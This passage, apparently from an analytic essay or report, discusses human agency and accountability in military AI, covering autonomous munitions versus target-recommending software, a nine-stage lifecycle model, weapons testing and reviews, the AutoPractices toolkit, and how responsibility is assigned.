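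Conn and Bode (2025) point out in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* that people can recall most conventional weapons if a mission changes. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they work where communications don't, but nobody can recall them there. When the enemy is jamming her radio, a commander has to either set tight limits on the weapon or not attack. She has much less excuse for launching a munition she can't stop if her radio works.

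Wood's argument also requires that the people involved act in good faith and know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, because they would no longer behave as they did when the commander set their limits.

### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood calls the munition a "will-extending" system because it carries out what the commander has decided. A person using a "will-offloading" system defers to the machine about what to do. Wood's main example of this second kind is decision-support software.

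On this view, a munition that nobody can recall may leave people with more agency than software that can't hurt anyone by itself. The commander had to think about tanks, bulldozers and buses before she could launch the munition, whereas the officer using the software receives an answer before she has thought about the question. Wood argues that getting the answer first affects everything she thinks afterwards, and the experiments on automation bias give this claim some support.

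One objection is that somebody also chose the settings of the officer's software. If the commander's limits extend her will, a general's settings may extend the general's will too. Wood replies that whoever launches an autonomous weapon must consider the full context of the engagement beforehand. But this separates the commander from the general only by how much each considered. The commander thought about one road on one night, whereas the general approved settings for every building in a district. If the general had studied each building, there would be little difference between them.

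The distinction also depends on how people use a system. Wood accepts that good design and training can make decision-support software extend its user's will. Conversely, a weapon can fail to extend its user's will. If a planning program suggests the area, time and target profile for a munition, and the commander accepts all three without looking, she has handed over her will before launch, even though the munition is the same. This is more likely if AI agents gather the information behind the suggestions, since *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* argues that such agents can cut people off from the decisions that determine an outcome.

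### Design as the main safeguard

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, puts the most important decisions even earlier. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that people control a military system mainly when they design it, and that attempts to correct its decisions in real time are "structurally fragile".

In Santoro's example, an intelligence report links a threat to a white van, and a soldier then sees one that might contain explosives or a plumber's tools. She has to judge which from its movements, the time of day and what is normal in the area. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle include them in a model, though many people think only a human can make such a judgment. If the clues aren't regular enough, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and tiredness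 distort. A situation too unusual for a model trained on a lot of data will probably confuse an exhausted soldier too.

Santoro also wants armed forces to decide in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, how to weigh missing a threat against killing a plumber, so that the answer doesn't depend on which soldier is on duty. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a sudden rise in the number of vans it flags, but they wouldn't second-guess each decision.

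Santoro's argument fits the officer's case well, since nobody should expect her to correct in ninety seconds a fault that developers introduced years earlier. But it doesn't account for information that is clear to a person and missing from the model. Suppose the local hospital's ambulances broke down yesterday, and a medic tells the officer at breakfast that it has borrowed some white vans. She is relying on a fact rather than intuition, and no engineer could have included that fact in the model because it wasn't true until yesterday.

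Santoro's criticism applies to an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses". The officer is in that position, but the soldier who talked to the medic isn't. A commander planning tonight's mission knows things that a designer couldn't have known last year, so designers can't replace her either.

### What a late decision can add

A decision close to the attack is useful when someone has information the system lacks, or has time to get it, and can still change what happens. A bus may arrive, a ceasefire may begin, or a tank crew may surrender, and the commander can't set a limit for every such event. The law also requires armed forces to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and they can do that only if someone can find out and intervene.

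Giving someone only the power to stop attacks is less dangerous than it may seem, because that person couldn't make the mistake of the USS Vincennes crew, who overruled a correct identification in order to fire. Wrongly stopping an attack can still be deadly. A tank that is spared may kill soldiers on the side that spared it, and a crew that wrongly cancels a missile defence may die.

A person at this stage is useful but easily influenced, because the two-way influence that Bode (2026) describes is strongest when armed forces deploy and use a system. The commander's munition would be safer with a working radio and someone at the other end, provided that person watched the road and had the authority to cancel the attack.

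A commander with a working radio should normally use both early limits and a late veto. If jamming or speed makes a veto impossible, control depends entirely on the limits. She should then launch only where she could justify the attack given everything that might plausibly enter the area.

### The officer's software in nine stages

In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue that people need to build in human agency throughout a system's life, from before development until the review after use, rather than rely only on the end of the targeting process. They describe twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns that arise across these stages.

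AutoPractices uses a lifecycle model from a research group at the IEEE Standards Association. The model has nine stages, which may overlap or come in a different order, and five activities that continue throughout, including training, testing and risk assessment. Conn and Bode, who helped write the model, say most discussion still concentrates on the moment of use. Even a detailed UN diagram of human decisions started only when political leaders considered using an existing system.

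The table shows the officer's software at each of the nine stages. Most of the people in the middle column are those listed for that stage in the Center for War Studies toolkit, and the decisions are examples.

| Stage | Who mainly decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Political and strategic leaders | Whether software should recommend targets at all, and whether it may do so in towns |
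| 2. Research and development | Designers and developers | Which pictures it learns from, and whether the screen shows the trucks or only a score |
| 3. Procurement | Procurement officials | Whether to buy it without seeing the training data |
| 4. Testing | Engineers, with legal and ethical advisers | Whether to test it on buildings where people work at night |
| 5. Training and fitting the system to its users | Officials who design military training | Whether officers learn how it fails |
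| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Political leaders and senior officers | Whether to use it in this war |
| 7. Operational command | Commanders | How many targets an officer must clear in an hour |
| 8. Tactical use | The officer | Whether to approve entry 17 |
| 9. Review | Commanders | Whether to pause, change or retire it after the strike |

Decisions at each stage restrict what people can do at later stages. If the air force buys software that shows only a score, trainers can teach the officer to be suspicious, but she still won't see the trucks. The toolkit warns that other people's earlier decisions may also leave commanders with less agency than they think they have. The officer's commander could in theory order a slower pace, but if the government bought the software to cut staff, there may not be enough people to do the work.

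According to Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), organisations choose a system's goals, its acceptable risks and the division of work between people and machines long before engineers write any code. They should therefore begin by asking whether to use the system at all. The officer's air force might have decided to let software organise pictures but not recommend targets. It would have lost almost nothing by deciding this at the first stage, but by the eighth it would have had to give up a system it had already paid for and trained people to use.

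### Testing and weapons reviews

Testers had a good opportunity to find the software's fault with the trucks, but an ordinary test could easily have missed it. Suppose they try the software on 500 buildings, five of which have deliveries at night, and it has a one-in-five chance of mistaking each of those five for a rocket store. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it makes no such mistake during the test. If it makes one, the testers may dismiss it as bad luck.

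If testers deliberately include 50 buildings with night deliveries, they should expect ten mistakes, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 70,000. But somebody has to think of night deliveries first, which is a good reason for the toolkit's advice to involve operators, lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers. Someone who has worked nights, such as a former police officer or baker, might be even more useful.

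Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore approve a weapon for some uses only. They might allow it against isolated depots but not in towns, which would give a commander a reasoned limit to start from.

It is less clear whether a state must review software that only recommends targets. Conn and Bode describe efforts to extend guidance on reviews to systems that support decisions about force. They also report that no common standards exist for testing military AI. One air force can therefore approve software after a test that another would consider worthless.

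The toolkit advises armed forces to test systems themselves as well as read the supplier's or an ally's results, to repeat the tests after updates, and to be prepared not to use a system that fails. Testers should also check whether users understand the system, because software that works perfectly in a laboratory could still overwhelm an officer with information.

For this purpose, Conn and Bode recommend Human Readiness Levels, which rate how ready a technology is for people to use on a scale from 1 to 9. The scale matches NASA's older one for technical readiness. The officer's software might score 9 on the technical scale and 3 on the human one. The US defence department adopted a standard for the human scale in 2025. Conn and Bode call the scale "a proven framework", but the initial research they cite suggests only that it makes developers consider users more. That is worthwhile, but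 it isn't evidence that users then make better decisions.

### The AutoPractices toolkit

The AutoPractices team asked its 49 experts what would strengthen human agency at each stage. The experts came from five groups: political and ethical, technical, legal, military, and civil society. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team circulated a survey with eight open questions, including one about which activities would damage agency. It also held interviews. The team arranged the answers into a preliminary list, which participants discussed at two workshops in May and June 2025. The 21 workshop participants then received a draft of the toolkit for comment.

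In one workshop exercise, participants had to decide whether an imaginary swarm of underwater drones should select which data to send or send everything over a slow network. The operator may miss something important if the drones select the data, or learn about it too late if they send everything.

In another part of the exercise, an operator recognises a harmless object that the drones can't identify. She could immediately teach the whole swarm to ignore such objects, or the change could wait until testers have checked it. Immediate changes give her more power over the system, but if she is wrong, every drone will repeat her mistake. Designers who want to strengthen agency sometimes have to decide which part of it matters more.

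The finished toolkit has 54 sets of practices, many of them about boundaries. Leaders should decide early where, when and against what types of target people may use a system, and which tasks are unsuitable for AI. A rule against recommending buildings in towns would have kept the bakery off the officer's list, however tired she was.

Other practices make it easier to challenge the software. An officer should be able to slow it down, override it or switch it off, and several people may need to review a target. The toolkit also suggests that the screen show the data behind a recommendation. If the officer had read "trucks at night" next to the 0.91, she would have had something to question. The toolkit recommends limiting the speed of decisions but doesn't say how many seconds are enough.

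Users should also be able to tell developers what goes wrong. This works only if their superiors welcome bad news. An officer reprimanded for slowing down her shift by reporting a doubtful target probably won't report the next one.

Training should cover how a system fails and how it may influence its users, and it should continue as the system changes. The toolkit extends this training to politicians, developers and senior commanders, which makes sense because the people who chose the software may understand it less than the officer does.

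Finally, people should keep records, from notes on gaps in the training data to a log of each targeting decision. The toolkit compares some of these records to an aircraft's black box, but acknowledges that documents don't reduce risk by themselves. For example, a note that the training pictures came mostly from deserts will help only if somebody reads it before deploying the software in a town.

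### Whether the practices work

There is little direct evidence that these practices work. The AutoPractices team collected expert opinions but reports no test of whether officers who follow the toolkit catch more mistakes. The project started from the assumption that armed forces should strengthen human agency, so its conclusions can't be used to prove that they should. The toolkit's advice on boundaries is not independent support for Wood's argument, because Wood was a participant and the toolkit cites Wood's article on limits before launch.

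The experts' opinions still deserve some weight, especially since armed forces already follow many of these practices with other equipment. The West Point cadets' results are also consistent with the idea that training helps, though they can't prove it. A better test would extend the planted-bakery exercise by giving only half the officers the new training and the more detailed screen, then comparing how many mistakes each group catches. The air force should also count the valid targets each group rejects, since an officer could catch every mistake by rejecting everything.

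### Fitting responsibility to the context

No air force would apply all 54 sets of practices to a program that predicts its demand for boots. *Context is Everything*, a policy note by Herwin Meerveld and Roy Lindelauf in the GC REAIM paper series, discusses the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization (MARC) framework, which fits responsibility to the context in which armed forces use AI.

The lifecycle model mainly describes when people decide, while a context-based framework describes what a particular use requires of them. Automatic missile defence over an empty sea leaves little time to think and endangers few civilians. A strike on a warehouse in a town needs more checking and may allow hours for it. The officer's software might reasonably apply one set of rules to tanks on a battlefield and another to buildings in populated areas.

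The two approaches work well together. The AutoPractices toolkit already recommends more human intervention as risk increases, and leaders can define the relevant contexts at the first stage of the lifecycle.

Context can become an excuse for reducing human involvement, because a commander under pressure can call almost any situation urgent. Armed forces should therefore decide in peacetime which conditions justify less involvement and who may declare that those conditions apply.

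### Too many people to blame

If agency is spread over nine stages, everyone may have a small part in the strike on the bakery without anyone having to answer for it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* begins with a 1961 warning from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, that people who delegate responsibility still have it.

Conn and Bode want armed forces to record who is responsible at each stage and to pass on knowledge about the system along with the responsibility. They would also hold people accountable for early decisions that contributed to a bad outcome. After a strike on civilians, investigators would ask who permitted the deployment and how responsibility had passed from one stage to the next. Conn and Bode think the usual question of what happens if a *system* misidentifies a target leaves out the people involved.

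Santoro adds that military justice already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. It could apply the same distinctions to engineers and buyers. An official who evaluated the software carefully would be judged differently from one who bought it after watching the supplier's presentation.

This answer works well when somebody made an identifiable decision. But nobody decided to ignore night deliveries, because nobody thought of them. Armed forces therefore need to make people responsible for investigating questions as well as for making decisions. If a tester's job is to find where the software fails, and she never looks outside the desert, she can be held responsible for that.

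Some of the people involved may also have lacked agency. Conn and Bode mention AI developers who don't yet expect anyone to put their programs into weapons. Such a developer couldn't have foreseen the bakery, and blaming her would be as unfair as blaming the officer. Conn and Bode also accept that holding people accountable for early decisions may require new laws.

An air force could also make one senior person answerable for the software as a whole, with the authority to withdraw it and a duty to find out what people learned at earlier stages. This wouldn't remove anyone else's responsibility, but it would give the bakers' relatives someone to ask for an explanation and an officer with doubts about a target someone to call.
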